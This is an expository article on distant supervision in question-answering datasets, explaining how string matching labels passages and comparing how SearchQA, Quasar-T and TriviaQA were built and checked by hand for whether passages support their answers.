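# Distant supervision in question-answering datasets: labelling passages by whether they contain the answer

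## Labelling a passage by whether it contains the answer

Question answering is the task of answering a question put in ordinary language, usually with a short answer such as a name, a date or a phrase. In many versions of the task, a program also receives a passage and has to find the answer there. A passage is any piece of text paired with the question, such as a whole document, a paragraph or a search-result snippet. In a simple example from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", the passage is a paragraph about meteorology that includes the words "falls under gravity", and the answer is "gravity".

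Question-answering programs learn from large collections of questions, each paired with a passage and an answer. Someone has to check that each passage supports its answer, and paying people to do this is slow. Distant supervision instead uses a rule of thumb to produce the training labels automatically. The usual rule in question answering is to start with a question and its known answer, search for text, and count a text as evidence if it contains the answer string.

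A retriever finds passages for a question in a large collection, and a reader produces an answer from the question and those passages. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) built a system with both parts. Their retriever compares the words and word pairs in a question with those in about five million Wikipedia articles and returns five articles. Their reader, a neural network, then scores the possible answers in every paragraph of those articles. They counted a search as successful if the answer string appeared anywhere in the five articles, which happened for 77.8% of SQuAD questions.

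Rajpurkar and colleagues used two scores for a reader's answers, and later work kept both. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that equal an accepted answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the predicted words that occur in the accepted answer, and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that occur in the prediction, then

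F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

When a question has several accepted answers, the highest score counts. If the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the reader returns "monsoon trough", EM is 0. F1 is about 0.67, because P is 1 and R is 2/4. Both measures compare only the answer strings, so a reader can get full marks from a passage that gives no reason to believe the answer.

### Starting from the passage or from the question

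SQuAD is the standard example of a dataset whose questions were written from the passages. Rajpurkar and colleagues took 23,215 paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each, highlighting the answer in the paragraph. At the recommended four minutes per paragraph and $9 an hour, writing the questions for the whole set would take roughly 1,550 hours and cost roughly $14,000. Workers could see the paragraph as they wrote, so it should support the answer. But when other workers independently answered the development and test questions, at least one of them found no answer in the paragraph for 2.6% of the questions.

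The weakness of this method is that people who have just read a paragraph tend to ask about what it contains, in words close to its own. To counter this, Rajpurkar and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and kept reminding workers to rephrase.

The other method starts with questions and answers that people wrote for some other purpose, and looks for passages afterwards. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) did this with quiz questions by trivia enthusiasts, gathering text from Wikipedia and from web search. The questions seem harder to match to their texts. In a sample of 100 questions with Wikipedia evidence, 40% needed information from more than one sentence, against 13.6% in the SQuAD team's sample of their own data. But nobody has read the passages with the questions in mind, because string matching replaces the crowdworkers who would have highlighted the answers.

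### The answer-presence assumption

Joshi and colleagues describe their data as a set of questions, each with an answer string and a set of documents. They discarded documents that lacked the answer string and assumed that each remaining document "does answer the question", which may be called the answer-presence assumption. They acknowledged that automatic gathering cannot guarantee that a document holds all the necessary facts, and estimated that the assumption holds over 75% of the time.

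They also gave a counterexample. One of their questions asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt in the Second World War to capture islands in the Aegean. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. A reader can work this out from one excerpt in the dataset, which describes the campaign and how its failure, and the Battle of Leros in particular, inspired the 1957 novel *The Guns of Navarone* and the 1961 film of the same name.

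A sentence that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as "a 1961 British-American epic adventure war film directed by J. Lee Thompson" contains the answer string and matches the question on the year and the type of film. But it does not mention the Dodecanese Campaign, which distinguishes this film from other war films of 1961. A person who did not already know the answer could not get it from this sentence, yet string matching gives it the same label as the excerpt about the campaign.

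A supporting passage, then, is one from which a reader could work out that the answer is correct. Whether a passage contains the string and whether it supports the answer are separate matters, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Passage supports the answer | Passage does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer string present** | Correct positive label: the excerpt on the campaign and the film it inspired | Spurious match (false positive): the sentence on the film's year and director |
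| **Answer string absent** | Missed support (false negative): a text crediting the campaign with inspiring "the 1961 Navarone film" | Correct negative label: a text on the geography of the Aegean |

Recent work on retrieval still has to separate whether a passage contains a known answer from whether it answers the question. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026), for instance, labels the two separately. *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists typical ways string matching fails. The string may appear in a list, a biographical note or an unrelated discussion. Conversely, a passage may support the answer without containing the string, through a paraphrase, an alternative name or a description spread over several sentences.

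Missed support is easy to overlook in a dataset like TriviaQA because the filter has already removed the passages that lack the answer string. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), which deals with long visual documents, found that for 96 of 208 questions, no page holding the relevant fact contained the answer string, so a string match could not have found the evidence. The proportion is probably lower for encyclopedia prose, so this figure should not be applied to TriviaQA.

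The usual remedy is to accept aliases, other strings that count as the same answer. Joshi and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia and used them in scoring, so that a correct answer given under a different name still counts. Aliases reduce the number of supporting passages that are missed, but each added string can also match passages that don't support the answer.

### Wrong mentions and wrong passages

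A TriviaQA example in *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter* (Cheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) shows two ways spurious matches arise. The answer is the comedian Joan Rivers, but the list of accepted strings also includes "Diary of a Mad Diva", the title of one of her books. Three paragraphs of the document contain a match. "Joan Rivers" occurs three times across the first and third paragraphs, but only two of those occurrences are in a context that supports the answer. The only match in the second paragraph is the book title, which does not answer the question.

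The extra "Joan Rivers" in the first paragraph is a wrong-mention error. The paragraph supports the answer, but that mention has nothing to do with the question. The second paragraph is a wrong-passage error because no mention in it supports the answer.

The two errors need different fixes. If the label marks the wrong mention of the answer, the passage still contains the right evidence, and a training method that can choose among mentions has some chance of finding it. If the passage itself is wrong, none of its mentions supports the answer, so the only fixes are to drop the passage or let the model decline to answer from it. Training on the passage as labelled rewards the model for producing the answer without evidence.

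Wrong mentions of the answer harm training when it requires an exact location. Joshi and colleagues' neural baseline had to be trained on the answer's position in the document. The trivia questions came without positions, so the researchers used the first match for the answer string. If that match is irrelevant, the model still learns to point to it.

The type of error also depends on how long the passage is. The sentence about the film's director is a wrong passage if it is a search snippet on its own. If it is part of a full article that discusses the Dodecanese Campaign ten paragraphs later, it contains a wrong mention in a supporting passage. Long documents therefore tend to turn wrong passages into wrong mentions, but they also give the reader more text to search.

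### Origins in relation extraction

Distant supervision came to question answering from relation extraction, the task of extracting facts from text as pairs of entities joined by a named relation, such as "Richmond is in Virginia". Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) gave the method its best-known form in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*. They credit earlier work in bioinformatics, including Craven and Kumlien's 1999 experiments with training on "weakly" labelled text.

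Mintz and colleagues wanted far more training data than people had labelled by hand. A standard hand-labelled collection had about 17,000 examples of relations. Freebase, a public database of facts, gave them 1.8 million examples covering 102 relations, but without sentences. They therefore searched Wikipedia for sentences containing two entities that Freebase linked by one of these relations. They wrote that such a sentence "might express that relation", but they used every one as a training example of it.

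A sentence can name both places in a Freebase fact without expressing the relation between them. Freebase records that France contains Nantes, but Mintz and colleagues' example, "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France", names both places and doesn't help a classifier learn how English expresses containment. Their classifier pooled the evidence from all the sentences naming the same pair, so one such sentence would carry little weight among many. The system extracted 10,000 new facts, of which 67.6% were correct.

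Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, objected that the distant supervision assumption was too strong, especially for text unrelated to the database. Their example is the investor Roger McNamee, who founded Elevation Partners. A newspaper sentence calling McNamee "a managing director at" the firm contains both names, but many managing directors did not found their firms. A model trained on it may wrongly credit other directors with founding theirs.

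They then checked 100 sentences by hand for each of three relations from both Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. About 31% of the newspaper sentences did not express the relation. They report about 13% for Wikipedia, although their figures for the three relations (20%, 20% and 10%) average nearer 17%. Either way, the newspaper's rate is much higher, and their explanation is plausible. Much of Freebase came from Wikipedia, whereas a newspaper names a person and a country together because something happened there, with no need to mention citizenship.

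They assumed instead that *at least one* of the sentences naming two related entities might express the relation. To identify which ones do, they gave each sentence a hidden yes-or-no variable and required at least one "yes" for each related pair. Precision on the 1,000 most confident predictions rose from 87% to 91%, cutting errors by nearly a third. This weaker assumption can still fail, because a collection of text may name two entities together many times without stating how they are related.

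Cheng and colleagues similarly loosen the assumption for question answering in steps. One can assume that every match in a document is correct, that every paragraph with a match has a correct one, or only that the document has a correct one somewhere. In the Joan Rivers example, the first two assumptions are false and the third is true. Cheng and colleagues assume that the document contains a valid answer. This is optimistic for TriviaQA, since by Joshi and colleagues' own figure up to a quarter of the documents may not contain one.

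### Why dataset builders adopted the rule

String matching came into question answering partly through work on databases. In *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2015) had questions with answers but no record of which Freebase facts supported them. They collected candidate facts for each question, kept those whose objects matched the most answer strings, and discarded the question if nothing matched. When facts tied, they preferred the one with the fewest objects, because a fact with dozens of objects can easily match an answer by chance.

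Chen and colleagues had the same problem with text. Three of their four question sets contained only questions and answers, without the passages needed to train a reader. Citing Mintz and colleagues, they ran their retriever on each question and discarded paragraphs that did not contain an exact match for the answer. They used the remaining paragraphs as training data, with no annotators involved.

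Most of the appeal was that the rule could attach text, at almost no cost, to questions that already had answers. Trivia sites, quiz shows and search logs had produced far more of these than any research group was likely to commission. At SQuAD's rates, the saving was modest for a set of that size, but it grows quickly with whole web pages. TriviaQA has more than 600,000 of them, averaging 2,895 words each. The rule also left the questions as people had written them, uninfluenced by any particular passage, and Joshi and colleagues argue that this makes TriviaQA hard.

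The hope that many examples would dilute the labelling errors carried over less well from relation extraction to question answering. Mintz and colleagues pooled all the sentences about a pair of entities before training on them, whereas Joshi and colleagues treated each web document as a separate training example because they expected the answer to recur across many pages. A web page that contains the answer string without answering the question therefore counts as much in training as a page that answers it.

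## How SearchQA, Quasar-T and TriviaQA were built

In 2017 three teams each released a dataset built by taking existing trivia questions, searching for text with each question, and checking the text for the answer. The datasets use the result of that check differently, which determines whether a page that contains the answer without answering the question becomes a training example. SearchQA dropped a question if none of its text contained the answer string, and otherwise kept all the text. TriviaQA dropped every document that lacked the string. Quasar-T dropped nothing for lacking the answer, but marked the questions whose text contained it.

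### SearchQA

Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) thought it unrealistic to write questions from a passage, as SQuAD's builders did. A general question-answering system has to search first, and the results include irrelevant and badly written text along with the useful text. They wanted that noise in *SearchQA*, so they collected its text with Google.

Their questions come from *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show whose clues are often deliberately roundabout. *Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017), a study of how rewording a question can improve the answer, quotes a clue whose answer is Doctor Strange, described as a "sorcerer & onetime surgeon" for whom travel is no problem.

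Dunn and colleagues took the clues and answers from J! Archive, a website that records them, and searched Google for each clue. From each result they kept the snippet, the few lines that Google shows under a link. Snippets average about 37 words and often consist of fragments. In their example record, the answer is "Klingon" and the clue describes a fictional language that Guinness mentions for its number of users. The snippet, from Wikipedia, first describes the Klingons as a warrior species, then skips to a mention of Guinness World Records and breaks off at "language by...", apparently just before the fact that the clue is about.

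Searching for a quiz clue tends to turn up pages that print the clue with its answer. To stop a program from finding answers by matching words, the SearchQA team removed every snippet that contained the exact clue, the episode's air date, or the terms "Jeopardy!", "quiz" or "trivia". They also checked by hand any web address that had supplied such snippets and occurred more than 50 times, and removed those that carried *Jeopardy!* questions and answers. A slightly reworded clue could still get through if its address occurred 50 times or fewer and its snippet contained neither the air date nor any of the listed terms.

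They then used the answer string for the first time, removing any question whose remaining snippets all lacked the answer. They did this "mainly for computational efficiency", presumably because a reader model that copies its answer from the text can learn nothing from text that lacks it. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they write that "each question can be answered entirely based on the associated snippets". This applies the answer-presence assumption to some fifty snippets at once. The filter doesn't guarantee that the snippets support the answer, because one chance occurrence of the answer in one snippet is enough to keep a question.

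The filter can also remove questions whose snippets support the answer. Each record holds a single answer string, and the paper mentions no aliases. The answer to the clue about the "Father of Our Country" and the cherry tree, which Buck and colleagues also quote, is "George Washington". If every snippet had said only "Washington" or "the first president", the filter would have removed the question.

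The team also kept only questions with answers of at most three words, and dropped clues for which Google returned fewer than forty pages. The paper gives no reason for either rule. With the length rule, answers average 1.47 words, and 58% are single words. This probably makes spurious matches more common, since a single surname is far more likely to appear in a passage by accident than a five-word title. The forty-page rule keeps the amount of text per question nearly constant, at an average of 49.6 snippets with a standard deviation of 2.1.

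After filtering, SearchQA has 140,461 questions and 6.9 million snippets. *Dataset Card for "search_qa"*, on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, lists 216,757 questions in the raw collection, so the filters removed about 35% of them. Dunn and colleagues report only the final total, so the number removed by the answer-string filter is unknown. The card also lists a version already split into training, validation and test sets, which total 216,136 questions. That is almost the raw total, so anyone who trains on this version is apparently using unfiltered questions, including many whose snippets never contain the answer.

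The paper splits the questions by year. The 99,820 training questions come from earlier seasons than the 13,393 validation questions and 27,248 test questions, and no year appears in more than one set. The split was meant to test whether a system could handle questions "from the future". The text is not split by year, however, so one web page can supply snippets for both an old clue in the training set and a newer one in the test set.

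### TriviaQA

Joshi and colleagues collected questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They dropped questions shorter than four words because they found these generally too simple or too vague, and gathered text for the rest in two ways.

For web text, they sent each question to Bing and took the addresses of the top 50 results. They removed pages from the 14 trivia sites, along with any page whose address contained the word "trivia", "question" or "answer". Then they downloaded the top ten pages and discarded PDFs and badly formatted files.

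TriviaQA collected its Wikipedia text by running TAGME, a program that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles, on each question and adding the article for every entity it found. The question about the Dodecanese Campaign should bring in the article on that campaign. TAGME sometimes picks the wrong article for an ambiguous name. The later check for the answer string will remove most of these articles, but not any that happen to contain the answer.

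They left the answer out of the Bing query "to avoid biasing the results". A search for the Dodecanese question together with "The Guns of Navarone" would favour pages about the film, all of which would pass the string check even though many never mention the campaign. When the query contains only the question, a page ranks highly because it resembles the question, and the presence of the answer is separate evidence that the page is the right one. Dunn and colleagues also searched with the clue alone, so SearchQA has the same advantage.

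The string check then removed every document that did not contain the answer. This check is more reliable for some answers than for others, because ordinary words and numbers can easily appear by chance in a long document. In a sample of 200 answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, but some titles are ordinary words, such as Joshi and colleagues' examples "barber" and "soup". Another 4% were numerical expressions.

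This leaves 95,956 questions, with 40,478 different answers, and 662,659 documents. The "over 650,000" in descriptions of TriviaQA is the number of triples, each consisting of a question, its answer and one document. Joshi and colleagues report about six documents per question, though their totals give 6.9. All of these figures are for the web part of the dataset. The Wikipedia part covers 77,582 of the same questions, with 138,538 articles. Joshi and colleagues split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing.

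TriviaQA's web and Wikipedia parts treat multiple documents differently. In the web part, each page is its own training example, so a question with seven pages appears seven times. Joshi and colleagues could not expect the same redundancy from Wikipedia, which generally states a fact only once, so they pooled all the articles for a question, 1.8 on average, into one example. A question that names two entities may bring in two articles that contain the answer string, only one of which connects the answer to the question. If each article were a separate example, the other would be wrongly labelled.

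Pooling weakens the assumption from "every document answers the question" to "the documents together answer it". If one of two Wikipedia articles is irrelevant, the pooled example is still sound as long as the other supports the answer, although the model has more text to search. Scoring is also by document for the web and by question for Wikipedia. For Wikipedia, the team's neural baseline read each article separately and chose an answer by adding up its confidence in each candidate across the articles.

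### Filtering the whole set or each document

Take a question with answer *a* and a set of passages *D* that a search has returned. The two rules are:

- **SearchQA:** keep the question and all of *D* if *a* occurs in at least one passage.
- **TriviaQA:** keep only the passages in which *a* occurs, and keep the question if at least one is left.

Given the same search results, both rules keep the same questions, since each drops a question only when no passage contains the answer string. They differ in which passages the model receives.

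Most of the passages kept in SearchQA don't contain the answer. *Evidence Aggregation for Answer Re-Ranking in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) reports that, on average, 16.5 of the 50 snippets for a question contain it. TriviaQA's rule would have removed the other two thirds.

Even passages that contain the answer vary a lot in quality. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about what the tune "Londonderry Air" is more popularly called. The answer is "Danny Boy". One passage states that the melody is better known with the words "Danny Boy". Another reads "londonderry air danny boy music ftse london i love you", which puts the two names side by side without showing how they are related.

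SearchQA's rule doesn't specify which snippets count as evidence, so whoever trains a model must decide. Dunn and colleagues joined all the snippets for a question into one text for their neural baseline, so no snippet needed a label. The more common practice, according to Wang and colleagues, is to train the reader separately on each passage that contains the answer. Doing this with SearchQA means applying TriviaQA's rule to snippets of 37 words instead of whole pages. If a snippet mentions the answer only in passing, there is no further text that might support it. SearchQA's more lenient filter can therefore lead to noisier labels than TriviaQA's strict one.

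If one snippet for a question contains the exact answer string, SearchQA also keeps snippets that support the answer under another name, and a better matching method could still find them. TriviaQA's filtered version removes such documents, along with those that don't answer the question, so a model trained on it gets no examples of texts for which it should give no answer. Joshi and colleagues noted that their data could support a task in which the model must learn when to abstain, and left this to future work.

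They also released the unfiltered data, with 110,495 questions and about 740,000 documents. The extra 14,500 or so questions are presumably those for which no document contained the answer. On the dataset's website, Joshi and colleagues recommend this version for work that includes searching, because not all of its documents contain the answer string. Wang and colleagues split its documents into sentences and kept the 100 sentences per question that shared the most words with the question. On average, 16.0 of the 100 contained the answer. This form of TriviaQA is much more like SearchQA than like the filtered version, and TriviaQA results are comparable only if they come from the same version.

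The text is no longer guaranteed to contain the answer if the model reads less of it than the dataset builders checked. Buck and colleagues gave their reader only the top ten SearchQA snippets, for performance reasons. For 10% of the questions, none of the ten contained the answer, and they counted those questions as failures. For their neural baseline on TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues cut documents to the first 800 words, which removed the answer string from about 17% of the development examples. For training, they used only documents with the answer in the first 400 words.

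### Quasar-T

In *Quasar*, Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen (2017) built one dataset about software and another, Quasar-T, about general trivia. They avoided commercial search engines because other researchers cannot vary the search step in a controlled way with them. Instead, they searched ClueWeb09, a fixed collection of about a billion web pages from January and February 2009.

The Quasar-T questions came from a list of just under 54,000 that a Reddit user had compiled and released in December 2015. The researchers removed true-or-false questions, multiple-choice questions and entries that their software could not parse, which left about 52,000. For each question, they fetched 100 pages from ClueWeb09, cut the pages into sentences of at most 200 characters, searched those sentences with the question and kept the 100 best matches. In a second version, each question has 20 longer passages of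 up to 2,048 characters. About 43,000 questions remained after the researchers dropped those that caused errors or returned nothing.

The Quasar-T paper is slightly ambiguous about whether the first search included the answer. It describes turning each "question-answer pair" into a query for ClueWeb09, but later says that both rounds of searching excluded the answer. If the later statement is right, Quasar-T left the answer out of its searches, as SearchQA and TriviaQA did. If the first query included the answer, the retrieved pages would lean towards text about the answer, and more of the matches would be spurious.

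Dhingra and colleagues kept questions in Quasar-T whether or not the retrieved passages contained the answer. The answer appears in the short passages for 69% of the questions and in the long ones for 71%. The rules used to build SearchQA and TriviaQA would have removed the other 30% or so. Keeping these questions lets researchers evaluate a whole system on all the questions and the reader alone on those whose passages contain the answer. But Dhingra and colleagues did filter the questions when training their own neural readers, using only those whose text contained the answer.

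Some answers count as absent only because the text words them differently. One question asks what Robin Williams was paid for Disney's *Aladdin* "in 1982" (the film came out in 1992), and the recorded answer is "Scale $485 day + Picasso Painting". An article could report both the fee and the painting without containing that string. Small differences in how strings are compared also seem to matter. Dhingra and colleagues found the answer in the short passages of 25,465 training questions, while Wang and colleagues kept 28,496 after discarding training questions without the answer in their passages. Neither paper explains the gap, but different treatment of capitals, punctuation or word boundaries is a likely cause.

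Dhingra and colleagues also criticize SearchQA for providing no text that lacks the answer, which they say makes it hard to study retrieval. In fact, two thirds of its snippets lack the answer. The criticism does apply to whole questions, because SearchQA includes none for which the search failed altogether, so researchers can't use it to study how a system should behave in that case.

### What removing quiz pages costs

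Dunn et al. and Joshi et al. both removed quiz pages before checking for the answer. This made sense because a program can find the answer on a page that prints it beside the question by looking for a copy of the question, and most questions that people want answered have no such page.

But a quiz page is usually a supporting passage. A reader who finds the question and its answer there can conclude that the answer is correct, if only on the page's authority. The page also covers every detail of the question, whereas an encyclopedia article may cover only some. The filters therefore remove some of the text most likely to support the answer, and any support in the remaining text is less direct.

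The order of the steps makes this worse, because the builders remove quiz pages before they check whether the remaining text contains the answer string. If quiz pages are the only search results that connect a clue with its answer, a single accidental occurrence of the string elsewhere keeps the question in the dataset, even though no remaining passage supports the answer.

Both filters also remove ordinary pages. SearchQA's removes any snippet with the word "trivia", including one from the "Trivia" section of a film fan site, where the obscure facts that quiz writers like tend to collect. TriviaQA's filters pages by address, so it can remove question-and-answer forums, which often have "question" or "answer" in their addresses, even though someone there may well have explained why the answer is right. TriviaQA's filter also misses some quiz pages, such as a blog that reprints a pub quiz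 under a neutral address, though SearchQA's would probably catch that from the wording.

Neither team reports how many pages its quiz filter removed or compares the text before and after filtering, so the size of the loss is unknown. It is probably tolerable for TriviaQA, because the answer-presence assumption is estimated to hold over 75% of the time in documents that had already passed the filter, so ordinary pages usually support the answer. The loss looks more serious for SearchQA, since a 37-word snippet seldom has room for enough evidence to make up for the explicit statement that a quiz page would have given.

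Dhingra and colleagues restricted the search to ClueWeb09 so that systems could not simply extract answers from the sources of the questions. The paper describes no filter for quiz pages, so ordinary pages were not removed by mistake. But trivia sites already existed in 2009, and some questions on the 2015 list may have come from pages in the collection. Because the collection ends in February 2009, it cannot support answers to questions about later events, so any match for those questions must be spurious.

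The counts of passages containing the answer in this table come from Wang and colleagues.

| | SearchQA | Quasar-T | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | *Jeopardy!* clues from J! Archive | Trivia questions compiled by a Reddit user | Questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league sites |
| **Source of text** | Google results | ClueWeb09, web pages from early 2009 | Bing results, and Wikipedia articles on entities in the question |
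| **Passage** | Snippet of about 37 words | Sentence of up to 200 characters, or text of up to 2,048 | Whole document, 2,895 words on average |
| **Protection against quiz pages** | Filter on the snippet's wording, plus a hand check of frequent addresses | Fixed collection from before the question list's release | Filter on the page's address |
| **Passage without the answer string** | Stays if another snippet for the question has the string | Stays | Goes |
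| **Question with no matching passage** | Goes | Stays, outside the answer-present subset | Goes, but stays in the unfiltered version |
| **Passages containing the answer** | 16.5 of 50 | 14.8 of 100 | All; in the unfiltered version, 16.0 of 100 sentences |
| **One example** | Question with all its snippets | Question with all its passages | Web: question with one document. Wikipedia: question with all its articles |
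| **Size** | 140,461 questions, 6.9 million snippets | About 43,000 questions, with 100 short or 20 long passages each | Web: 95,956 questions, 662,659 documents. Wikipedia: 77,582 questions, 138,538 articles |
| **Division into training and test data** | By year, with later years for testing | 3,000 questions each for validation and testing | Random, 80% for training |

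## Hand checks of how often the labelled text supports the answer

Joshi and colleagues estimated from a hand-read sample of TriviaQA that a document containing the answer also supports it over 75% of the time. The SearchQA paper does not report a similar check. Other researchers have since run smaller checks on related data, some using language models instead of human readers as judges.

### TriviaQA's annotator

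Joshi and colleagues asked one person to answer 986 questions from Wikipedia documents and 1,345 from web documents, all taken from the development and test sets. They told the annotator to answer if the text contained the minimal set of facts the question required, and otherwise to abstain.

This rule is lenient because trivia questions often contain more clues than a reader needs. One question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. A document that mentions only that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City is enough.

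Measured against the original answers from the trivia sites, the annotator was right on 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions (elsewhere the paper gives 79.6% and 75.3%). If the questions were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals are about 77% to 82% for Wikipedia and 73% to 78% for the web.

These figures measure how often a person answered correctly, and Joshi and colleagues also use them as the human score for comparison with programs. They could overstate or understate how often the text supports the answer. An annotator who overlooks a fact in a long web page lowers the figure even though the page supports the answer, and one who already knows the answer may raise it. The paper doesn't report how often the annotator abstained, and no second person repeated the work, so the size of these errors is unknown.

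Whether a passage supports an answer also depends on what background knowledge readers may use. In a separate sample of 100 Wikipedia questions with their evidence, 17% required common sense or outside knowledge. One asks for Madame Bovary's first name, and the evidence describes a novel called *Madame Bovary* that focuses on "a doctor's wife, Emma Bovary". Most people would accept that as support, but the reader has to assume that the wife is the title character.

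It is also unclear how much text each verdict covers. Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, treat the 75.4% as a share of question-document pairs. That seems right, because the 1,055 web questions that passed the check have only 1,094 documents, whereas TriviaQA's web questions average about seven each. The 881 Wikipedia questions that passed have 897 articles, compared with an average of 1.8 per question in the full set. Either the annotator read one article per question, or the researchers kept only the articles with the evidence. If the annotator read only one, the share of questions with support somewhere in their pooled articles would be higher than 79.7%.

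### The verified subset

Joshi and colleagues kept the questions that the annotator answered correctly, along with their documents, as a verified subset for evaluating models. A wrong answer on this subset is more likely to come from a model error, because a person has already found the answer in the text.

The size of the subset doesn't match the percentages. If the annotator answered 79.7% of 986 Wikipedia questions correctly, the subset should have about 786 of them. The paper lists 297 for development and 584 for testing, a total of 881, or 89%. For the web, 75.4% of 1,345 is about 1,014, but the paper lists 1,055. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because both sets of figures are supposed to describe the same questions.

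The sizes agree with the paper's total of 1,975 verified examples (881 Wikipedia questions plus 1,094 web documents), so the mismatch is between these counts and the percentages. The researchers may have computed the percentages by strict string comparison and later accepted more answers by eye, or the annotator may have done more questions afterwards. The paper gives no support for either explanation, and the figures cannot be reconciled from what it reports. The share of Wikipedia questions with enough evidence could be 80% or closer to 89%.

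Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, used the verified Wikipedia questions for development and counted 430, not 297. Their texts averaged 783 tokens (words and punctuation marks), which is short for TriviaQA and suggests that they cut the documents. The annotator's verdict applies to the whole document, so a shortened version may lack the evidence.

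Verified documents lose the answer less often when they are cut, though. Joshi and colleagues cut documents to their first 800 words for their neural baseline, which removed the answer string from about 17% of all examples but only 10% to 13% of the verified ones. A likely reason is that a document about the subject of the question tends to mention the answer early, while a chance match can come anywhere.

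### One hundred wrong answers

Joshi and colleagues also examined 100 wrong answers that their neural baseline gave on Wikipedia development questions. For 19 of them, none of the documents contained the evidence. In another 15, the answer came after the 800-word cutoff, so it was not in the model's input.

The researchers considered the 19% consistent with the annotator's 79.7%, but the two percentages are shares of different totals. The 19% is a share of the model's errors, and the model was wrong on about 60% of the questions. Unsupported questions that the model got wrong therefore make up about 11% of all questions. Any unsupported questions it got right would add to that share.

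If 20% of questions lacked support and the model failed on all of them, they would make up about 34% of its errors. If only 11% lacked support, as the size of the verified subset implies, they would make up about 18%, close to the 19% found. That slightly favours the lower estimate, but 100 errors are too few to settle it, since the 95% interval around 19% runs from about 12% to 28%. A model can also get some unsupported questions right by guessing.

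Three of the 100 errors had a wrong reference answer, which no accurate document could support. For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one author checked TriviaQA's answers more directly by looking up 100 questions online. The reference answer was right for all 50 questions from a subset built for that study and for 47 of 50 others. Wrong reference answers probably explain only a small share of the cases where the labelled text doesn't support the answer.

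### SearchQA's volunteers

The closest figure to a hand check for SearchQA comes from a test of human performance. Dunn and colleagues randomly split 13 data science master's students into two groups. Each student had up to 40 minutes to answer as many questions as possible by clicking on words in the snippets. One group saw only questions with one-word answers and got 66.97% right. The other also saw questions with longer answers and got 42.86% right. The second group's F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 57.62%.

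The snippets may support the answer to more than two thirds of the one-word questions, because many of the students' wrong answers may simply mean that they didn't find the evidence in time. The students averaged 47 questions each, with at most about 51 seconds per question. Each question came with some 1,850 words of snippets, which take about seven minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Dunn and colleagues found the scores much lower than expected and suspected that the snippets were too fragmentary and the students too tired.

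A student's right answer is also poor evidence that the snippets support it. The paper describes no way to abstain, so students could guess, and some *Jeopardy!* clues can be answered from memory. Dunn and colleagues tested a program that ignores the question and picks the snippets' most distinctive word, one that is frequent in them but rare elsewhere. It was right on 12.7% of the test questions with one-word answers, and the answer was among its top five words for 49.0%.

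The accuracy figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the snippets in SearchQA support the answer. A proper check would need readers with enough time to go through all the snippets and mark the ones that justify the recorded answer.

### Checks on other collections

Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021), in *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, checked passages by hand before training a reader to recognise which ones hold evidence. They used Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, and sampled 20 training questions for which at least one of the top three retrieved passages contained the answer string. In 30% of the cases, the passages with the string gave no evidence for the answer.

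One question asks who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the recorded answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. The matching passage mentions that Mendeleev's work "had been published", but it is mainly about the chemist John Newlands, who sorted the elements into eight groups. Someone relying on this passage would probably answer "Newlands". For a question about who plays Skyler in the television series *Lab Rats: Elite Force*, all three passages list the actress Paris Berelc in the cast, but none gives her role.

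The 30% figure is six cases out of 20, and its exact 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so spurious matches could be uncommon in these results or could outnumber the genuine ones. Estimating a rate near 30% to within five percentage points would take about 320 cases. The study shows that spurious matches occur even among the highest-ranked passages, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common they are.

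*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many documents in a language model's training text were relevant to each question by counting those that mentioned both the question's main entity and the answer. In a larger check, the researchers read one such document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

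Part of the gap between this 33% and TriviaQA's 75% comes from Kandpal and colleagues' stricter standard. Their example question asks which New York building, the tallest brick building in the world in 1930, a named architect designed. They put one document in the "some relevant information" group because it names the architect of the Chrysler Building but omits the height record. TriviaQA's annotator could well have accepted that document, as in the Brigham Young case. Even with this group added to the 33%, the total is only 60%.

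The rest of the gap probably comes from the search. TriviaQA's web documents had ranked highly in a search for the whole question before being checked for the answer, whereas Kandpal and colleagues used general web text. The 75% therefore measures the combined performance of the search engine and the string check, and a string check on less carefully chosen text would probably do worse.

### Language models as judges

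A person can read a few hundred documents for a study, but TriviaQA has more than 600,000. Recent work has therefore used language models to classify whether a text is sufficient to answer the question. How far these classifications can be trusted depends on how the researchers validated them.

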